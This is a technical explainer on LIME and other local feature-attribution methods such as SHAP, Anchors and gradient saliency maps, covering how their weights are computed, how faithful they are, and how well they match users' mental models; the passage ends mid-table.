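# LIME and other local feature-based explainers, and how well they match users' mental models

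## What is a local explainer, and what is a user's mental model?

A local explainer explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by listing the parts of the input that influenced it, usually with a number beside each part. The best-known example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Local explainers belong to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to the people who use them. Someone who reads such a list forms beliefs about how the model works. Psychologists and designers call these beliefs a mental model, and much of an explainer's value depends on whether that mental model is right.

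### One patient and one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their method with a doctor who uses a model to diagnose flu. The doctor enters that the patient reports sneezing, a headache and no fatigue. Each entry is a feature, and the model is a classifier because it assigns the whole set of features to a class, "flu" or "not flu". A black-box classifier is one that people can study only by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs. Sometimes the maker keeps the workings secret, but often they are open and too large to follow. A single prediction of a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on interpretability.

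Good test scores are not enough to tell the doctor whether to act on the output. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which patient ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A classifier that uses the ID does well on held-out records from the same source and badly on new patients. The fault would be hard to detect from the predictions alone, but a list of influential features would include the ID. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that explanation is unnecessary for systems whose errors have no serious consequences and for systems already validated through long use, and give postal code sorting as an example. In their view, explanation is needed when designers cannot fully specify what they want from a system and so cannot test for all of it.

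For the flu patient, LIME returns a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards "flu" and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Suppose the numbers are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. These are feature attributions, signed numbers that measure how far each feature pushed this prediction towards or away from a class. Feature importance measures only the size of the influence. The importances here would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the doctor could not tell from them that the missing fatigue had lowered the score for flu.

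The list is also a local explanation because it concerns one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim link the difference to the user's purpose. Someone who wants to know why a bank rejected a particular loan application needs local reasons, while someone looking for bias across all applications needs the general pattern. The doctor is like the loan applicant, and the hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier is more like the person looking for bias. Local reasons do not by themselves add up to a general pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter for a given patient, and vice versa.

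Molnar separates models that people can read directly, such as a very short decision tree, from models that need a separate method to explain them after training. Explanations of the second kind are called post-hoc. LIME is post-hoc and also model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only the classifier's outputs. It alters the input many times, records the results and fits a simple model to them. A hospital can therefore replace the classifier and keep the explainer. However, the explanation is itself a kind of model and may describe the classifier badly. For that reason, Molnar considers attribution methods less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

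If the doctor submits an X-ray in place of a list of symptoms, the features are pixels, and nobody can read a table with a number for each. The usual solution is a saliency map, which draws the attribution as a heat map over the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave an early recipe. If a classifier merely multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the size of the weight would show how much the pixel mattered. Deep networks are not linear in this way, but near a given image a linear function approximates them:

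S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here I is the image, S(I) is the score for the class, b is a constant, and w holds the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A small change at a bright spot would change the score a lot. The absolute value discards the direction of that change, so this early map strictly shows feature importance. LIME's image maps use larger patches of similar pixels and keep the sign.

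### Mental models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can anticipate events and decide what to do. His favourite example, according to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that gave the right tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. A model in Craik's sense must produce the right outputs for its inputs, but it need not resemble what it represents.

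Philip Johnson-Laird later developed a theory of reasoning from a similar idea. People who hear a description build a model of each possibility it allows, and they accept a conclusion if it holds in all of those models. The quick, intuitive models include only what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false, which leads to confident mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the television, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Learning that Jane is kneeling by the fire does not establish that she is looking at the television, although it seems to. The part about Mark may be the true one, which would make the part about Jane false as a whole, but she could still be kneeling by the fire while looking elsewhere.

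Donald Norman applied the term "mental model" to machines. His 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes the target system, the conceptual model that designers or teachers devise as an accurate account of it, the user's actual mental model, and the scientist's reconstruction of that mental model. In the clinic, these are the classifier, its documentation, the doctor's beliefs, and what an experimenter infers from the doctor's answers. The reconstruction matters for all the research in this field because experimenters never observe a mental model directly.

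For Norman, as for Craik, the purpose of a mental model is to let a person understand and predict a system's behaviour. Norman did not expect the model to be accurate. The models he found in users were incomplete and unstable, and users confused devices that looked alike. People using pocket calculators pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, because following one rule for every calculator spared them from remembering which ones did.

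Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, applied the concept of mental models to systems that learn from data. They define mental models as internal representations, built from experience, that allow people to understand, explain and predict phenomena and act accordingly. Someone who believes that a computer keeps typed text only after they press "save" can predict that switching it off too early will lose the work. Kulesza and colleagues call this a functional model, which is enough for using the machine. A structural model also covers how and why the system works, and a person needs one when the system does something unexpected. For users of a classifier, a mental model is their working beliefs about how it behaves, which they use to predict its behavior and decide when to rely on it.

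The flu example shows how such beliefs go wrong. Suppose the classifier counts a headache towards flu only in patients who also sneeze. The patient above had both symptoms, so the weight of +0.3 for the headache was correct. The doctor reads the list and concludes that headaches raise the flu score in general. The doctor therefore expects "flu" for the next patient, who has a headache but does not sneeze, and the classifier returns "not flu". The list did not show which other patients its weights applied to. As with Jane and the television, the doctor's mental model was missing the condition that mattered, in this case sneezing.

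Experience does not reliably correct such beliefs. *Who's Thinking?* (Datta and Dickerson, 2023) gives the example of the button at a pedestrian crossing, which in many cities does nothing. People who press it eventually get a walk signal anyway, so they have little reason to doubt that it works.

### Three links between the classifier and the decision

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) state the reasoning behind most explanation tools as a hypothesis that good explanations give users a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the step from explanation to mental model in two. The explanation must reflect what drives the AI model, and its accuracy must then carry over into users' understanding. This makes three steps in total, and each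 can fail while the others hold.

An explanation is correct to the extent that it matches the model, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity. If the list gives sneezing +0.4, the flu score should depend on sneezing about that much for this patient. Kulesza and colleagues divide correctness into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that each thing in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. Describing the classifier through a simpler model makes the explanation less sound, and leaving out part of the classifier's reasoning makes it less complete. LIME is designed to do both, because a person could not absorb the full account.

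People forming beliefs from an explanation may not read the list as its makers intend. A doctor may take +0.3 for a probability, or for a medical fact about headaches, when it only describes the classifier. Hoffman and colleagues argue that being an explanation is a property of an interaction rather than of a statement, because what explains something to a person depends on what that person already knows and wants to find out. Their list of things users ask has separate entries for "Why did it just do that?" and "What will it do next?" A local attribution addresses the "why", but the doctor with the second patient needed to know what the classifier would do next.

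A better mental model may not lead to better decisions. The doctor might understand the classifier well and still follow it when it errs, for lack of time or better evidence about the patient. Good decisions also do not prove that the explanation worked, because a doctor who ignores a misleading explanation and relies on medical training may treat every patient correctly.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

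Four outcomes are easy to confuse, because a successful explanation would be expected to improve them all.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | How well the person's mental model matches the system | Test questions; predictions of the system's output |
| Perceived understanding | How well the person feels they understand it | Ratings of one's own understanding |
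| Trust | The person's attitude towards the system | Ratings of confidence in the system |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's advice | The share of good and bad advice that the person follows |

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, and measure it by asking users to rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying." These ratings cannot measure whether users understand the system correctly. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) measured both knowledge and confidence in users of a music recommender. They asked six multiple-choice questions about how to steer the recommender, scored each answer +1 if correct or −1 if wrong, and multiplied that score by a confidence value from 1 to 4. The total ranges from −24 to +24, and someone who is fully confident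 in six wrong answers gets the lowest score. Scoring confident errors below unsure ones is sensible, because a doctor who knows that they do not understand a classifier will at least check its output.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a doctor may distrust the classifier but follow it anyway because the hospital demands it. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified. A good explanation of the classifier that relies on ID numbers would therefore make the doctor stop using it. Similarly, reliance is appropriate when the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

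### Two tests of understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tasks that require a person to use a mental model. In one, forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the output is wrong. For example, if a patient has hay fever but the classifier outputs "flu", the correct answer is "flu".

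A doctor can often predict an accurate classifier's output by diagnosing the patient, without learning anything about how the classifier works, so the prediction score may reflect medical skill instead. Baer and colleagues therefore use artificial data about which participants have no prior knowledge, so that predicting better than chance should require some grasp of the classifier's rule. It also helps to compare people who saw explanations with people who did not, since both groups bring the same skill to the task.

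In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the model's output for a case. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe showing people an input, an output and an explanation, and asking what must change for the model to give a different, desired output. They allow for variants, including one in which the experimenter makes the change and the person predicts the result. For example, the doctor learns that the classifier returned "flu" for the patient with sneezing and a headache, then predicts what it would return if the patient did not sneeze. Repeating "flu" would be wrong if the change alters the output, so the doctor needs a belief about how sneezing affects the output in this particular case, which a local attribution is supposed to supply.

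### Three levels of evaluation

Simulation tests fall in the middle of a scale that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose for evaluating explanations. The least demanding kind of evaluation on that scale, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. Researchers instead compute a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in the list or the drop in the flu score after they delete the top-ranked symptom. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation being tested. Without that validation, a method can score well on a property that makes no difference to people.

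Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Participants can be laypeople, which makes large samples affordable, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is. This category includes both simulation tests and the simpler exercise of showing people two explanations and asking which is better, although such a preference is weak evidence of understanding.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the explanations with ones that human experts write for the same cases. These experiments are slow and expensive and take up specialists' time, but they are the only direct test of whether the doctor decides better. If the result is poor, the experiment does not show whether the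 weights were wrong, the doctor misread them, or a correct belief about the classifier made no difference to the treatment. Researchers need the cheaper tests as well to find out.

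## How does LIME turn one prediction into a list of weights?

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's responses. The surrogate is usually a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score for an altered copy of the input from the parts still present in that copy. Its coefficients are the weights in the list. The surrogate only has to approximate the classifier near the input being explained, so it can be short even if the classifier has millions of parameters.

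### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin_{g ∈ G} L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input, such as a patient's record or a film review, and f(x) is the probability that the black box f assigns to one class. LIME explains each class of interest separately. For one photo, Google's Inception network gave a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador", and LIME produced an explanation for each. The guitar was in fact acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard.

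The surrogate g comes from a family G of models that a person can read. G could contain short decision trees, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models throughout. The proximity measure πₓ defines what counts as "near" x. The loss L grows as g departs from f in that neighbourhood. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by counting its non-zero weights. "Argmin" means the g that makes the sum smallest, and this g is the explanation, ξ(x).

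The two terms conflict because a surrogate with more features can match the black box more closely but is harder to read. In practice, the user chooses a maximum number of features, K, in advance. Ω is zero for any surrogate with at most K features and infinite for all others, so LIME looks for the best fit within that limit.

### "Not bad", step by step

In an invented example, a sentiment model returns the probability that a review is positive and scores the review "not bad" at 0.8.

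LIME first needs an interpretable representation of the input. For a review, this is a row of 1s and 0s with one entry for each distinct word, where 1 means the word is present and 0 means it has been removed. "Not bad" is (1, 1), and removing "bad" gives (1, 0). The sentiment model itself may use long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues write x′ for the original input's row and z′ for an altered copy's row.

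LIME then switches parts off at random. A review with 30 distinct words has over a billion subsets, so LIME draws a sample of them. "Not bad" has only four subsets, including the full review and the empty text, and the example uses each once.

Next, LIME turns each row back into a text z that the black box accepts, and queries the black box for its score f(z). Suppose the black box scores "not" alone at 0.3, "bad" alone at 0.1 and the empty text at 0.5.

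Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a proximity weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The original has distance 0 and weight 1. In the example, D² is the number of missing words and σ is about 1.2, so texts with one missing word have a weight of 0.5 and the empty text has a weight of 0.25.

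The fifth step is to choose the K features. Trying every combination would take too long, because a text with 50 distinct words has about ten billion possible sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues use lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty, all weights are zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the formula, and LIME stops when it has K of them. The example sets K = 2, so LIME keeps both "not" and "bad", whereas with K = 1 it would keep only "not".

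Finally, LIME fits the weights of the chosen features by weighted least squares. It minimises

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

over all the copies. The solution for the example is

g = 0.1 + 0.4 · "not" + 0.2 · "bad"

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not.

| Text | Row | Model's score | Proximity weight | Surrogate's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
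| "not" | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| "bad" | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| (empty) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

Multiplying each error by its proximity weight gives +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. These products add up to zero over all four texts, over the two that contain "not" and over the two that contain "bad". Because all three sums are zero, no other intercept and weights can bring the weighted loss below this solution's 0.09.

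The user would see "not" +0.4 and "bad" +0.2. The surrogate has only one number for "bad", so it has to average two opposite effects. Adding "bad" to "not" raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, while adding it to an empty text lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1. The proximity weights make the first effect count for two thirds and the second for one third, so +0.5 and −0.4 average to +0.2. The same calculation for "not" averages +0.7 and −0.2 to get +0.4. The positive weight for "bad" may look like a mistake to the user, because the model scores "bad" alone well below an empty text.

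The surrogate also gives the original review 0.7, where the model gives 0.8, because a formula that only adds up word weights cannot represent a combination of words whose effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. According to the documentation of lime, the Python package that implements the method, the software reports the surrogate's prediction for the original input and an R² score, which measures how well the surrogate fits the model and equals 1 for a perfect fit. In this example R² is about 0.53, so the surrogate accounts for roughly half of the weighted variation in the model's scores.

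The proximity weights are a choice, and the result depends on them. If all four texts count equally, each word's two effects count for one half each, and the fit becomes

g = 0.275 + 0.25 · "not" + 0.05 · "bad"

The model has not changed, but "bad" has lost three quarters of its weight. The surrogate's score for "not bad" falls to 0.575.

LIME can also produce a list with few or no nonzero weights. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the method to explain a decision tree that detects spam in YouTube comments. The tree gave "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99, which dropped to 0.17 in copies without "channel!". LIME gave only that word a nonzero weight. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", it gave every word a weight of zero because removing words did not change the prediction.

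### Text, images and tables in the released code

The package follows the same outline for every kind of input but departs from the 2016 paper in several details. By default, it selects features without lasso, adding them one by one if the user asks for six or fewer. For longer lists, including the default of ten, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. It also fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the squared weights. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that this penalty hardly matters with thousands of samples and a few dozen words.

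For text, the code first picks at random how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which words. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten are removed together and share one weight in the list. Users can switch to a mode that treats each position separately, which the documentation recommends only for classifiers that use word order.

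Images need an extra step, because changing one pixel rarely changes a prediction. LIME therefore divides the image into groups of pixels called superpixels. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure. An algorithm called quickshift groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. In each copy of the image, LIME then keeps or replaces each superpixel with equal probability. The 2016 paper greyed out the replaced superpixels, but the code by default fills each with its own average colour. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive weights, and doesn't see evidence against the class unless they ask for it.

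Tables are the least intuitive case, because a column such as body temperature cannot be absent in the way that a word can. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the code instead splits each numerical column into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data. Suppose the top range for temperature is "above 37.4 °C" and the flu patient has 38.9 °C. To make an altered patient, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random in each column and draws a value from it. The feature is 1 if that range contains the flu patient's value and 0 otherwise. A line in the list therefore reads "temperature above 37.4: +0.2" and does not distinguish 38 degrees from 40.

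For yes-or-no columns, LIME draws values according to their frequency in the training data and records whether they match the patient's. This is how "no fatigue" could have a weight in the flu example, where the −0.1 compares patients without fatigue to patients with it. So "off" means "has a different value" in a table and "deleted" in a text. Because LIME draws each column independently, it can produce patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant man.

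| Default setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| What LIME switches off | A word, wherever it occurs | A superpixel | A range or category |
| What takes its place | Nothing | The superpixel's average colour | A random value, usually from another range or category |
| Altered copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance between rows | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

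The cosine distance depends on the angle between two rows, and for LIME's rows of 1s and 0s it depends only on the share of parts that are off. The code uses the kernel exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the width in the table. (For text, the software gives the width as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100.) A text missing half its words gets a weight of 0.50, one missing three quarters gets 0.14, and an empty text gets 0.0003. The kernel for tabular data reduces weights much less. An altered patient who differs from the original in every column has a weight of about 0.41, so a "local" explanation of a table row draws on much of the dataset.

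Molnar's chapter *LIME* calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem, because nobody has a good way to set its width. The documentation of eli5, another package that implements LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

### SHAP

LIME's closest relative is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a year later. It also returns one signed number per feature, but it takes the numbers from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. The features are the players and the model's score is the payoff. The share φᵢ of feature i is

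φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The last bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added in random order. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the score when i is added, taken over all possible orders.

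The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3, while adding it second raises the score from 0.1 to 0.8. The average of these changes, −0.2 and +0.7, is +0.25. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and +0.5, which average +0.05. These averages match LIME's weights for the equally weighted fit because there are only two words. With three or more, averaging over orders and LIME's fit usually give different results.

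SHAP starts from a baseline, here the model's 0.5 for the empty text, and adds the feature weights 0.25 and 0.05 to get exactly the model's 0.8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input gets no credit, and that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, the feature's share does not fall. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet all three conditions. LIME's default weights do not meet all three, since they give 0.7 for "not bad" instead of the model's 0.8.

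SHAP's values add up to the exact total, but they can be less accurate than LIME's when used as a formula for other texts. They would give "not" alone a score of 0.75 and "bad" alone 0.55, while the model gives them 0.3 and 0.1. That is an error of 0.45 on each, compared with 0.2 for LIME's first surrogate. SHAP divides up one score, and its values don't necessarily predict how that score changes when a single word is removed.

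Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if it uses a different kernel:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty input, which forces the formula to match the model on both. For a text of ten words, a copy with one word missing and a copy with only one word left both have a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five words has a weight of about 0.0014. The kernel thus does not measure proximity. This version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of feature sets, because the number of sets doubles with every added feature.

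The empty text is a convenient baseline for the example, but most models cannot accept an input with missing columns. SHAP's definition instead fixes the features in S at their actual values and takes the model's expected output over the values the other features could have. The baseline is then the model's average prediction, so SHAP explains why this patient's score differs from the average score across patients.

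### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's weights with a rule because the weights don't show which other inputs they apply to. The paper illustrates this weakness with two sentences. In one, "not" appears before "bad" and LIME gives it a positive weight. A user might then expect "not" to have a positive influence in the other sentence, where it appears before "good" and has a negative influence.

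An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. Its precision is how often altered inputs that meet the conditions receive the same prediction as the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the set of conditions with the highest coverage among those that reach it.

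In the invented example, a score above 0.5 counts as positive and the four texts are equally likely. The rule "contains 'not'" covers two texts, of which only "not bad" is positive, so its precision is 0.5. The rule "contains 'bad'" does no better. The anchor is the rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. It expresses the dependence between the two words, which the additive formulas of LIME and SHAP can only average out.

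Finding real anchors requires a search because there are too many possible rules to try them all. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round, it estimates each candidate rule's precision by querying the model on altered inputs, uses most queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and keeps the best ten for the next round. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with others of the same part of speech, which produces more natural sentences than deleting them. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of how Anchors works on text, the rule for one positive restaurant review consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

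Anchors work badly for borderline predictions. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record changed the prediction, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age bracket and occupation, so it applies to hardly anyone else. The researchers concede that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, though users may still generalise wrongly from them.

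### Gradient saliency maps

The gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues do not require altered copies of the image. A single backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, whereas LIME needs a thousand queries. However, gradient maps require access to the network's internals, so they cannot explain a black box.

Words are either present or absent, so the sentiment model has no derivative with respect to "bad". Suppose, however, that it accepted fractions of a word, n for "not" and b for "bad", and computed

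f = 0.5 − 0.2n − 0.4b + 0.9nb

This reproduces all four scores. At the full review, where n = b = 1, the derivatives are 0.7 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad". Removing either word alone lowers the score by that word's derivative. LIME produces almost the same numbers if the empty text has a weight near zero, as it does under the default text kernel. With that kernel's weights and each text counted once, the fit is −0.4 + 0.7 · "not" + 0.5 · "bad".

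The similarity extends beyond this example. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyzes SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. It proves that SmoothGrad's output equals, on average, that of a LIME variant for continuous inputs, provided that both use the same random noise. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that if the model is sufficiently smooth, LIME's weight for a superpixel resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which average the derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the example, that average is 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", the same as SHAP's values.

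| Method | Starting value | "not" | "bad" | Total for "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.275 | +0.25 | +0.05 | 0.575 |
| LIME, default text kernel | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.05 | 0.8 |
| Gradient of the smooth version | none | 0.7 | 0.5 | none |

All five rows describe the same model and review. They differ because each word's effect depends on the other word, and each method averages over that dependence differently.

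Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, whose channels respond to larger patterns. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over the image to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero, producing a coarse heat map that shows only the evidence for the class.

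### Submodular pick

A person who wants to judge the whole model has time to read only a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure, submodular pick, that chooses which explanations to show. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. LIME explains every candidate input and puts the absolute sizes of the weights in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j across the whole table is

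Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

so a word that matters in many reviews ranks above a word that matters in one. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of them. Each feature counts once, however often it appears.

Suppose LIME has explained three reviews and the budget is two. The first list is "not" +0.4 and "bad" +0.2, the second is "not" −0.5, and the third is "dull" −0.36. The importance of "not" is √0.9, or about 0.95, while "bad" has about 0.45 and "dull" has 0.6. The first review covers the most importance, 1.40, so it goes in first. The second would then add nothing, because "not" is already covered, so the third goes in and adds 0.6.

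The procedure picks explanations greedily because finding the best possible set is computationally intractable for large collections. An explanation never adds more coverage as the chosen set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

The pick is good at showing which features a model uses, but the example also shows that it does not account for features that work in both directions. The second review was the only one in which "not" counted against a positive rating, and the procedure skipped it because the table W does not record whether a weight is positive or negative. A user who reads the two chosen lists would see "not" only as a positive word.

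It also takes a lot of computation. By default, the package draws 1,000 inputs, explains them all and returns five explanations. At 5,000 queries per text, that is five million calls to the black box.

### Limits that Ribeiro and colleagues conceded

Some model behaviour cannot be expressed in a given representation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole image, so no superpixel contains it. Switching off a patch of sky or a face leaves the rest of the photo sepia, so the weights will not show that the model relied on the tone. More samples would not help, because LIME never produces a copy of the photo in a different tone.

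The LIME paper also acknowledges that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. "Not bad" is a small example of this. The paper suggests estimating how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, then showing that estimate to the user or using it to choose a different kind of surrogate. A low R² can warn the user that the surrogate fits poorly, but a high R² only means that it fits the copies LIME happened to make.

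Other gaps were practical. Submodular pick needs features it can compare across inputs, so it had no version for images, where superpixel 12 in one photo is unrelated to superpixel 12 in another. The paper offered no theory of how many samples are enough. Using 5,000 samples to explain a random forest's prediction took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, but explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

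In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues added that any method that works by altering inputs must vary them enough to expose the model's behaviour, while changing parts that people understand. For images, they had to paste the fixed superpixels onto unrelated pictures, which produced beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies. The network still classified these images as "beagle" with over 90% confidence. This result was informative about the network, but it would never encounter such images in use.

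## Are the weights true to the model?

To check whether LIME's weights are correct, researchers need to know which features drive the model's predictions, which they cannot see in a black box. Many tests therefore use models simple enough to inspect directly. If LIME explains these models incorrectly, there is little reason to trust its explanations of a neural network. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because simple models are the easiest for a linear surrogate to approximate.

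### Tests with a known answer

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could find the words a classifier used to judge book and DVD reviews. They trained a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, which adds up the weights of a few words, and limited both to ten words per review. LIME then listed ten words for each prediction. On average, the lists contained over 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. Another method, which removed one word at a time, did much worse on the tree, where changing a single word often has no effect. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only together.

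This test did not check the signs or sizes of the weights, and a list of ten had room for every word the classifier could use. A second test came closer to checking sizes, and it included a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which is too complex for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed it. A program simulated the user and saw only the explanation. It subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words and rejected the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. The program judged predictions more accurately with LIME's explanations than with any of three alternatives, for every classifier tested. LIME's weights therefore helped predict how a classifier would respond to losing several words at once.

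In a third simulation, the program had to choose between two random forests that did equally well on the validation data, though one was at least five percentage points less accurate on new data. The researchers had added ten artificial words that correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the new data. The program treated any artificial word in an explanation as untrustworthy and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. It chose the better forest most often with LIME explanations selected by submodular pick.

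### Linear models, trees and simple images

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out mathematically what LIME's weights for a table approach as the number of altered copies grows. They used a slightly simplified version of the algorithm and a linear model:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, LIME's weight for feature j is close to the model's coefficient aⱼ multiplied by a factor that depends on LIME's settings and on the input. If the model ignores a feature, aⱼ is zero and so is the weight, apart from sampling noise. They later proved the same two results for the default settings of LIME's released code.

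However, the factor differs from one feature to the next. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that it did not use. LIME's weights were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. LIME found the right features and signs, but it gave one of two equally strong features almost three times the weight of the other. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of the second feature disappeared. They advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

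The cause is that LIME works with ranges. For a linear model, the factor is the feature's average value inside the input's range minus its average outside it. Suppose a flu score rises by 0.1 with every degree of body temperature, and LIME has divided temperatures into four ranges. The table gives the weight the default method would approach for a patient in each range. The last column is for a decision tree that returns 1 above 38 °C and 0 otherwise, and it assumes that 60% of the temperatures LIME draws from the top range are above 38 °C.

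| Patient's range (°C) | Average in range | Weight, linear model | Weight, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 36.6 | 36.4 | −0.11 | −0.2 |
| 36.6 to 37.0 | 36.8 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
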